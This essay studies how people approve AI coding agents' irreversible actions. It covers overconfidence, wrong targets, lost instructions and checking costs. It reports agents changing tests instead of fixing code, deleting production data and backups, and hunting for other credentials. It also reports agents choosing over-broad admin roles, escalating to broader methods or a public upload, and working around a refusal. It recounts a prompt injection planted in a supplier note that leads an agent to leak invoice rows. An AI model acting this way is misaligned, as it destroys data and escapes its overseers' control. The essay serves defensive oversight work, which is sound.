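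Even careful reading may not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised AI agents that produced code with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed those defects. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied substantially. Likewise, the engineer in the invented example could have read her approval prompt three times without learning what was on the volume.

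People who pay less attention to prompts may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That can work well for file edits, which are easy to reverse, but it works badly for irreversible actions, because a user who notices a deletion can stop further ones but can't undo it.

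The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described hurried approvals, but the survey has no separate figure for haste. The closest figure is the 42.1% who sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning, which combines lack of time, fatigue and too much information as reasons. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. People like him may hurry even without a deadline, because they use the agent to save time.

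Neither Anthropic nor Yan reports giving participants a deadline, so their results are for people who could take as long as they liked over each prompt. A deadline would more likely raise these approval rates than lower them, since hurried people followed more bad advice in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles when they saw the advice first. The rate could rise much further among people who reviewed every action in Yan's study (40.3%) than among the testers (86.4%).

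## Why a mistaken proposal can look certain

Harmful proposals often read just like sound ones, so a reviewer who has only the wording to go on has little sign that anything is wrong. An AI model can write a fluent, confident recommendation even when it misunderstands the system it is working on, because its skill with language doesn't depend on understanding that system correctly.

The model behind an agent works from its instructions, the user's messages, the files and logs it has opened, and the output of earlier commands. If these leave something out or give a false impression, the model can reason well and still reach a harmful conclusion. In the invented example of the online shop, no server was using the volume "orders-archive-2", so the agent reasonably inferred that it was an "unused leftover". It would have described a real leftover in much the same words.

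### Four ways to get the system wrong

In the shop's case, the agent was missing the fact that the accounts department had no other copy of the refund records. Reading more logs might not have helped, because facts like this may exist only in a contract or a colleague's memory. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. If searching logs has the same effect, an agent could become surer of its recommendation without finding the missing fact.

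Agents can also confuse a test resource with a live one. Suppose a company set up a database called "billing-new" for trials, later moved its customers to it and never renamed it. An agent asked to empty the test database could easily choose that one. A similar mix-up reportedly led to the deletion of PocketOS's production database. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent was working on a task for the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of production.

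Ji and colleagues also tested how agents handle unclear targets. They gave 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, to five combinations of agent and model, and varied the wording while keeping the system the same. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agents changed something other than the target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. That rose to 75.1% when the instruction used a vague phrase, such as "the old one", that fitted several candidates. The agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The researchers had switched off approval prompts and used mostly small models, so these figures don't predict how often current agents propose the wrong target at work.

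An experiment with puzzle pieces suggests why such a mix-up comes without warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had AI models pick out a piece from a person's description. When the other pieces closely resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models were often almost as sure of a single wrong piece as they were of the right one, instead of spreading their confidence over the similar pieces.

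A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness eventually replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. Suppose an engineer tells the agent at 9 p.m. to keep the night's payment files until the bank has confirmed them. By midnight, the summary lists the faults and the attempted repairs but not this instruction. The agent then proposes deleting the payment files to free space. It mentions no conflict because nothing in its text tells it to keep them. The engineer remembers giving the instruction, so she may assume the proposal respects it. Zhong and colleagues, who found lost instructions in 28 of their 290 reports, point out that a better model alone can't solve this, since the instruction is no longer there to follow.

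An agent may also treat removing a symptom as fixing the fault. Suppose an alert goes off because 20,000 orders are waiting in a queue, and the agent proposes emptying the queue. The alert stops, but the orders are gone and the program that should have processed them is still broken. Zhong and colleagues describe agents doing the same with software tests, changing what a test checks for instead of fixing the code. This mistake is hard to notice even after the engineer approves the proposal, because the first thing she sees is the result she wanted.

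### Confidence and accuracy

An agent's confidence is useful to a reviewer only if it matches how often the agent is right. Researchers call this calibration. When a well-calibrated agent makes claims with 90% confidence, 90% of them are true. Nobody can judge calibration from a single claim, because a false claim made with 90% confidence may be one of the expected 10%.

How confident an agent sounds, the probability it states and how often it is right can all differ. An agent might write "this volume is unused", give a probability of 90% when asked, and be correct for 70 of the 100 volumes it describes this way. Comparing the 90% with the 70% shows that the agent is overconfident. An approval prompt normally includes only the sentence, so a reviewer can't make that comparison.

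When researchers do ask agents how likely a solution is to be correct, the answer is often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked a second agent, running on the same model, to estimate the probability that each finished solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

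Asking the second agent to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so they were no more useful for identifying failures. These models usually failed the tasks tested, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the gaps may be smaller today.

Even good calibration may not help a reviewer decide what to refuse. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every claim a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell from those probabilities which claims are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4.1 how likely each puzzle piece was to be the right one. Its average confidence in the piece it chose was 55%, and it was right 53% of the time. But when one of its correct choices is compared with one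 of its mistakes, both picked at random, its confidence is higher for the correct choice only about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Agents add another difficulty, because their proposals often depend on a series of earlier steps. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps and is right 95% of the time at each. If its mistakes always occur together in the same sessions, all ten steps will be right in 95% of sessions. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 60%, and if no session has more than one mistake, it is 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task.

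One study tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over early and late steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A good average record therefore gives little reassurance about a proposal made at the end of a long session.

### How wording changes what people accept

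Emphatic wording is an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and express certainty or doubt in each answer. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two smaller models. The researchers also note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, than on emphatic ones. Approval prompts usually state the action plainly, so an agent can seem sure without using emphatic wording.

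The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations in different styles. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AI's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions, though the effect was small in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

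Expressions of doubt can reduce this reliance. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) found that people who saw the AI express uncertainty relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately, particularly when the AI expressed doubt in the first person.

An AI's expressions of doubt help much less if they don't coincide with its mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI placed one. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they judged the AI's action from its message, much like an engineer reading an approval prompt. The AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers varied what each group saw and asked participants whether they would accept each move.

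| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with doubt added when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the board | 30% | 65% |

Participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones when they saw the original messages. An exact description helped even when it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for.

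To reach 36%, the researchers had to know the right answers so they could add doubt only to wrong moves, which nobody can do in production. When they relied on the model's own uncertainty, they also added doubt to some correct moves, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Participants also accepted slightly more of the mistakes shown without doubt, 62% compared with 56%. That difference may be due to chance, but a reviewer used to seeing warnings could take their absence as reassurance. The participants' choices had no effect on the recorded games, so people with something at stake might respond differently.

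### What an approval prompt leaves out

An accurate prompt can also mislead, because it shows the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a routine request to build a program can hide a theft. Building runs code from other people's packages, and if an attacker has tampered with one of them, that code can read the user's private keys.

A command can also affect more than the target it names. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to silence a false alarm from one test server, and it proposes editing a rule that all the servers share. The proposal mentions the alarm she complained about, but approving it silences the same alarm in production. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents did more than the task required in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% for other kinds of task. Many of the instructions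 were deliberately vague, which raised all these rates. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared mechanisms, such as traffic routing and alert rules, where a change affects much more than the object in the request.

Sometimes no single step looks harmful. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. But sending the file would disclose the rows that the user had said not to send, and the disclosure could not be undone.

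Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request. In their study, which included both kinds, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description, and still approved 43% when it showed the exact details of the pending action. They did better when the prompt also showed the user's restriction and the earlier steps.

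Two proposals that each look safe can together make a loss permanent. Suppose an agent proposes keeping database backups for one day instead of thirty to save space. Two hours later, it proposes deleting a table that seems to be out of use. The engineer approves both. The first proposal touches no live data, and the second looks safe because the company has backups. Three days later, somebody needs the table, but the last backup that contained it has expired.

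### Whether agents warn the reviewer

Agents can state doubts, and they sometimes stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, so a reviewer who expects a risky proposal to come with a warning may not get one.

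How often an agent asks depends on both the model and the harness. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, in 44.5%. One OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in another company's. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not consistently more often when the action was more dangerous. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact. This is a serious weakness because a question is most valuable before an irreversible action.

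Newer models still ask users questions fairly rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Across all the models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said. When the task was to take an action, agents asked in 78% of runs if the user had requested a review first, but in only 16% if the user had told them to act.

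Evidence on whether the questions help is mixed. *PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task with and without a question, and four models did better in the runs where they asked while five did worse. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points when the user's goal was unclear and by 8 points when background information was unclear. These estimates assume good answers, which a person under time pressure may not have. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a question has to concern something that affects the result, and the user has to be able to answer it. At 2:40 in the morning, the engineer at the online shop probably couldn't have said whether the accounts department had another copy of its records.

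She could have challenged the agent instead, but its reaction might not have helped much. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with a coding agent, one participant complained that the agent "never stopped thinking it knew how to solve the problem" while it was wrong. Another said he trusted it less because it would undo a change whenever he told it the change was wrong. An agent that gives way this easily will also abandon good proposals when challenged.

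## How to check an irreversible proposal before approving it

A reviewer can notice a few warning signs within seconds, and a short check will find some of the errors. She needs this evidence because neither an agent's wording nor its reaction to a challenge reliably shows whether a proposal is wrong. But checking takes time, and during an outage the delay can do more harm than the check would prevent.

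People who are generally careful don't necessarily check actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code can't replace checking actions, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps they use agents more and so hear about more problems, but the result casts doubt on whether reading about accidents makes people careful.

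### Warning signs

The signs differ a lot in how much evidence supports them.

| Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nobody has verified the target | Experiments |
| A new kind of action comes late in a long session | Experiments on long sessions; inference about the new action |
| The agent offers a destructive step as cleanup or a shortcut | Accidents |
| Nobody has tested the recovery route | Accidents and a few small tests |
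| The urgency comes from the proposal and not from the incident | Inference only |

The evidence is strongest for the unverified target. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents changed the wrong thing far more often when the instruction was vague, so a reviewer can start by checking her own request for vague wording. If she asked the agent to remove "the leftovers", the agent decided what counted as a leftover, and she needs to know how. Words such as "unused" and "duplicate" are conclusions, and she can ask for the observations behind them. For example, she can verify that no server has used a volume since March, though this doesn't establish that the data is worthless.

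Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and by then the agent may have lost an instruction given early on. New kinds of action are worth watching for a separate reason. The agent's earlier work is little evidence of how it will handle them. For example, an agent that has made forty good file edits may still not know which database to delete.

Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, during a long-running session, tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

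"Cleanup" is a warning sign because it implies that the things to be removed have no value, and the reviewer needs to find out whether that is true. Most cleanup is harmless, so the word alone is weak evidence. It deserves more attention when the agent proposes a broad method just after a narrower one has failed. Grigorev's agent wrote "I cannot do it" about deleting the duplicates one by one, then turned to "terraform destroy". In another case from Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both fallbacks affected far more than the original method would have. Anthropic chose its examples to promote the automated reviewer, so they show that such fallbacks happen but not how often.

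An untested recovery route increases the damage a mistake can do, though it doesn't make the proposal more likely to be wrong. Grigorev thought he had backups until he needed one, and the Swedish production company's backup had failed. The usual sign of an untested route is that people say there are backups but can't say when one was last restored.

An invented deadline could rush a reviewer just as a real one does, and in the experiments hurried people followed more bad advice when they saw it first. None of the recorded accidents clearly shows an agent creating false urgency. An agent might write "delete these logs now to prevent data loss" when the disk-space graph shows that the disk will fill in four hours. The reviewer can ask whether the deadline would exist if the agent had proposed nothing. In the online shop's case it would, because the shop was losing sales before the agent read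 any logs. The agent may also have noticed a real deadline that everybody else missed, so a deadline that appears only in the agent's proposal is a reason to check the graph, not to refuse.

### The check, in order

1. Say what will no longer exist afterwards.
2. Confirm the target from a source other than the agent.
3. Confirm that recovery works.
4. Look for a reversible step that limits the harm.
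5. Ask what waiting costs.
6. Approve, narrow, postpone or refuse.

Nobody appears to have tested this sequence as a whole. An experiment supports the first step, and the other steps are based mostly on accidents and on reasoning about what would have prevented them.

#### Say what will no longer exist

The reviewer should be able to describe the loss in one plain sentence that doesn't repeat the command, such as "the volume orders-archive-2 and everything on it will be gone". For a message or a payment, she should describe who will have the information or the money afterwards. If she can't finish the sentence, she needs to look up the missing part. The engineer at the shop would have had to look up what "everything on it" included, and Grigorev would have had to check what the state file listed.

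Many people read only part of a request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission prompts, 31.8% said they check the file named in the prompt and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title, but neither habit shows them what the action would do.

Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that do some of this checking for the reviewer. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Every volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

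| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

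Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the combined effect seems to have helped further, but that is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The statement described the effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but never called the request a violation. The reviewer had to compare the effect with what the user had allowed.

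Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. A one-sentence description can therefore miss a loss at the end of a long chain. It can also be wrong if the reviewer copies it from the agent's message. The volunteers received facts from a program that recorded what the agent had done, whereas an engineer may have to collect them herself.

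#### Confirm the target from another source

For the shop's volume, other sources include the cloud provider's own console, a list of who owns which data, and the accounts department. A source is independent if it draws on different evidence. A second agent that reads the same logs will probably miss the same fact, and in tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agreement between models didn't indicate that they were right. Yet 39.1% of participants in a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they use another tool or agent to review an agent's work. Such a review can catch a mistake in the code, but it can't reveal a fact that neither agent has seen.

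A colleague may know things that aren't in any log. Airlines have a second person check some cockpit actions. Inner Airmanship's *If an error is possible, someone will make it* (2016), written by an airline pilot, describes six "irreversible items" that the other pilot must positively confirm before anyone flips the switch.

The second person helps only if an objection stops the action. Code7700, an aviation site, describes an accident in which a faulty solder joint feathered the propeller on an ATR 72's second engine, turning the blades edge-on to the air so that they stopped producing thrust. The pilot flying pulled back the power lever of the working first engine. His colleague called out the correct lever and briefly questioned what he was doing, but did not persist. They shut down the working engine, and the aircraft stalled.

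A reviewer can get a more useful answer from a colleague by asking "Which volume would you delete?" before mentioning the agent's choice. She should wait for the answer before approving the deletion. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people under time pressure followed fewer bad recommendations when they gave their own answer before seeing one.

Confirming the target's name may not be enough. The console would have correctly shown that no server was using "orders-archive-2", but not whether the data was needed. To find that out, somebody had to look inside the volume or ask the people who used it. A confirmation can also go out of date. Grigorev's state file changed between his first look at the duplicates and the destroy command, so an accurate list from earlier in the evening would not have protected him. The final check of the target should come immediately before the approval.

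#### Confirm that recovery works

A full restore test is usually too slow for an emergency. Grigorev's new nightly job takes 20 to 30 minutes just to create a database from the latest backup, and his platform is fairly small. During an outage, the reviewer can realistically ask how old the newest backup is, when somebody last restored one, and whether the proposed command would delete the backups too. The last question would have helped Grigorev most, because his snapshots disappeared along with the database.

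If the approver can't find out whether an action can be undone, she should treat it as irreversible. Hossain and colleagues built the same caution into their monitoring program, which reports "unknown", never "allowed", when evidence is missing.

Even a backup that somebody restored successfully last week can't bring back newer data or recall a message that has already reached someone.

#### Look for a reversible step

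A reversible step can replace the irreversible one or reduce the harm of waiting. Instead of deleting a table, an engineer can rename it and see which programs fail. She can move files to another disk, disable an account without removing it, or hold a payment. If the shop's engineer could copy the volume to storage outside the company's limit, she could delete the original and still have the refund records.

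A reversible substitute has to solve the original problem. Disconnecting "orders-archive-2" from its server would be easy to reverse, but it wouldn't free any space if the provider counts disconnected volumes towards the limit. Reversible steps can also do harm before they are reversed. Renaming a table that a hospital uses for medication records could endanger patients before anyone changes the name back. If the claim that the substitute is reversible comes from the agent, the reviewer has to check that too.

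#### Ask what waiting costs

The reviewer needs to know roughly how much each minute of waiting costs and whether waiting past some point will do permanent damage. She should estimate both from the facts of the incident, for example from the number of orders the shop normally takes at that hour. The manager's repeated requests for news add to the pressure on her but don't change the cost of waiting.

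This step can miss harm to other people. An hour of payroll downtime may cost the company almost nothing while its employees wait for their rent money. The step can also overstate the loss, because some customers who can't order at 2:40 in the morning will order later that morning.

#### Approve, narrow, postpone or refuse

Her approval should cover only the exact command she checked. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details change after the review. If the agent corrects a file path after she has checked the command, it has made a new proposal, even if the correction seems small.

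Narrowing a proposal means approving only part of it, such as deleting one named folder when the agent asked to delete every folder older than a month. This limits the damage but doesn't make the approved part less likely to be wrong. Postponing works best if the approver settles what she is waiting for, such as a reply from the accounts department, and when she will decide without it.

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another method. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. He couldn't tell whether its new approach avoided what he had ruled out. It is therefore better to refuse the outcome ("keep all refund records, whatever method you use") as well as the command. The agent can still misread or lose that instruction, so its next proposal needs to be checked too.

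The same interviewee asks agents why they want to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it himself. This gives him another chance to check the target, but it won't help someone who copies the agent's command without understanding it.

### When a check is worth the wait

Suppose that the reviewer will approve the proposal unless a check finds a problem. Whether she should check depends on five quantities:

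- p is the chance that the proposal is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one.
- L is the loss if she approves a wrong proposal.
- c is the cost of delay per minute.
- t is the number of minutes the check takes.

If she approves at once, the average loss is p × L. If she checks first, she pays c × t whatever she finds, and the errors that the check misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is cheaper when

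c × t + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c × t.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what the delay costs.

For example, a proposal might have a 2% chance of being wrong and causing a $1,000,000 loss. If each minute of delay costs $500, a six-minute check costs $3,000. If the check finds 80% of errors, it prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $16,000. It would still break even if the chance of error were only 0.375%.

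The answer reverses if delay costs $20,000 per minute and everything else stays the same.

| | $500 per minute | $20,000 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of the check | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Average result of checking | $13,000 gained | $104,000 lost |
| Break-even p | 0.375% | 15% |
| Longest check worth making, if d stays at 80% | 32 minutes | 48 seconds |

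An expensive outage is a reason to check faster, but even a quick check can be better than none. If the outage costs $20,000 per minute, a 20-second check that finds half of the errors costs about $6,700 and prevents an average loss of $10,000. A reversible step, such as sending customers to a spare site, can also make a longer check worthwhile. If that step cuts the cost of delay to $1,000 per minute, the six-minute check costs $6,000 and is once again worth making.

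#### How realistic the numbers are

The 80% is an assumption, and Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests a lower figure for a quick review. Their fullest prompt stopped about 56% of the errors that got through with the short description, and added about 17 seconds to each decision. With d at 56%, the six-minute check in the example prevents an average loss of $11,200, still well above its cost. But the many unsafe requests in that experiment probably kept people alert, and the prompt had already collected the facts for them.

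The rule also leaves out the time the shop stays down after the check finds an error, while somebody looks for another repair. If that takes an additional hour at $500 per minute, each error caught saves $970,000 instead of $1,000,000, a small difference. At $20,000 per minute, if another repair took more than 50 minutes, the outage would cost more than the $1,000,000 loss. The check would then be useless, because the company would do better to accept the loss even if it knew the proposal was wrong.

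The calculation also omits false alarms. In the experiment, approval of safe requests was about six percentage points lower with the fullest prompt than with the shortest. If a check wrongly stops 6% of sound proposals and each mistake prolongs the outage by half an hour, at $500 per minute, false alarms add an average of about $880 to the cost of checking. That is small compared with the $16,000.

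Finally, the rule uses averages, so it suits a company that can absorb the loss. If losing $1,000,000 would close the business, its owner has good reason to check even when the delay costs a little more than the average loss that checking prevents.

#### Whether to check again

A reviewer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop checking. If p is 2% and a check that catches 80% of errors finds nothing, the chance that the proposal is wrong falls to about 0.4%. A second check of the same quality would cost $3,000 and prevent an average loss of about $3,250, so it would barely be worth making. A third would prevent an average loss of only about $650.

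This assumes that each check can find errors the previous one missed. Rereading the same prompt finds almost none of the remaining errors (d is close to zero), however long it takes, but a first call to the accounts department might reveal most of them.

### The value of keeping options open

The rule is a simple case of an older idea in economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. If society preserves the area now, it can still develop it later, after learning more, but it can't undo the development. A comparison that uses today's best estimates and ignores what people may learn is therefore biased towards development.

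Waiting has extra value when you can learn something and still act on it. Economists call this quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to someone who cares only about the average result. A reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School summarises their conclusion as a case for developing an area more slowly when the development is irreversible and the area's future value is uncertain. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year as Arrow and Fisher's paper, called this the "irreversibility effect".

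In the illustrative case, waiting six minutes without learning anything would cost $3,000, but using that time to check gains $13,000 on average. The difference of $16,000 is the quasi-option value. If the engineer keeps the volume at 2:40, she can still delete it at 2:46, but she can't use anything she learns after deleting it.

In Arrow and Fisher's setting, knowledge about a natural area may arrive over the years without the decision-maker's help, but during an outage somebody usually has to look for it. If a manager delays a deletion by ten minutes "to be safe" and nobody investigates in that time, she takes on the downsides of the delay without gaining anything.

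### When delay does damage too

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the missile the Patriot crew thought they saw had been real, waiting could have killed them. A patient who needs a drug immediately may die while a doctor confirms the dose.

The objection is correct, because the economic theory's argument for waiting depends on being able to reverse the decision to wait. A society that limits pollution can relax the limits later, but it can't bring back an ecosystem that pollution has destroyed. If waiting also destroys something, the reviewer is choosing between two permanent losses, and "when in doubt, wait" is no longer a safe rule.

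The calculation can include this if she lets the cost per minute vary. Suppose a failing server will lose unsaved orders worth $2,000,000 ten minutes from now. At $500 per minute, a six-minute check still costs $3,000, but a twelve-minute check costs $2,006,000. When there is a hard deadline like this, she should first ask what waiting costs, because the answer determines how much of the check she has time for.

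Often nobody knows when waiting will cause permanent damage. If each minute of delay carries a 1% chance of permanently losing $500,000, it adds about $5,000 per minute to the cost of waiting. In the illustrative case, that cost would rise from $500 to $5,500 per minute, and the six-minute check would cost about $33,000, more than twice the loss it prevents. A small risk of permanent harm from waiting can therefore make the check not worth doing, just as a very expensive outage can.

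A more practical objection is that the rule depends on p, which is hardest to estimate under pressure. Confidence is a poor guide, since the pathologists in the countdown experiment felt about as confident with the countdown as without it. Instead of estimating p, the reviewer can calculate its break-even value and judge whether p is likely to be higher. In the illustrative case, she only has to decide whether more than about one in 267 proposals like this would be wrong.

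It would be hard to rule that out for a target that nobody has verified. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested with vague instructions changed the wrong thing in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Agents at work may do far better, but even a hundredth of that rate would be twice the break-even value. At $20,000 per minute, the break-even value is 15%, and the reviewer would need a specific reason for doubt, such as a warning sign, to justify six minutes.

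The loss is uncertain too, and people can misjudge it in both directions, as Grigorev did. She can try a high and a low figure, and if both give the same answer, she doesn't need a better estimate. If L is $100,000 instead of $1,000,000, the six-minute check prevents an average loss of only $1,600, which is less than the $3,000 it costs. A two-minute check that found most of the same errors would still be worth doing. A company can roughly estimate L and c in advance, so that the person on call doesn't have to do it at 2:40 in the morning.

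## How to set up approvals and recovery in advance

Someone checking an action at 2:40 in the morning relies on safeguards set up weeks earlier, such as a backup that the agent can't delete. It makes sense to start with recovery, because if a company makes most actions recoverable, fewer need a person's approval, and the approver can give each one more attention.

### Make actions recoverable

Delayed deletion removes data from use as soon as somebody approves the deletion, but erases it only after a set period. With a 30-day period, the shop's accounts department could have had its refund records back the next morning. The right length depends on how often people use the data, because they don't notice a file is missing until they next need it. A table that the payroll department opens once a month needs a period longer than a month.

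Delayed deletion might not have brought the shop back, though, because the hidden volume might still have counted towards the storage limit. The company could have kept some storage in reserve for the engineer on call to release, and then she wouldn't have needed to delete anything.

Backups need to be separate from the data they protect, so an account that can delete the original shouldn't have permission to delete the backup. The request that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its snapshots. Regular restore tests show whether a backup works, and they give future approvers the date of the last successful restore and how long it took. A backup that takes nine hours to restore can't end an outage quickly, but it would still have saved the refund records.

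Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what an agent can reach. An agent whose credentials work only in the test environment can't damage production by confusing the two. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reportedly made that mistake. This protection fails if the agent can get other credentials. Anthropic describes an agent that could not log in to a service partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens.

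An agent may also ask for more access than its task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. The company's automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

Separate environments don't help when the work is in production, as it was for the shop's engineer. A company can still let the agent read production data but allow only a person's account to delete it.

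### Hold changes until a person commits them

Holding an agent's changes protects files more strongly, because the real files stay as they are until a person commits the changes. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, works this way and sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system.

1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS edits a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent and leaves the original in place.
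2. The agent sees the files as they would be after its changes, so it can continue working.
3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user gets a list of all the remaining changes and either commits or drops them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Suppose an agent deletes 40 temporary files and, by mistake, a folder of customer contracts. The agent no longer sees the contracts, but they are still on the disk. If the user notices the folder in the list of changes and discards them, the company loses nothing. The extra work takes little time. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files took an additional 3.5 seconds.

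Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent notices hidden damage when it gets such a list after each command. In each of 11 tasks, a routine command also did something destructive, such as a code formatter deleting documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight.

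In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the changes because they seemed to be part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal deployment step. YoloFS still held these changes, so a user could have rejected them.

No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show that a user would have done so. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder is easy to spot in a short list. A hurried user who receives a list of 3,000 changed files may approve it as carelessly as she would a command.

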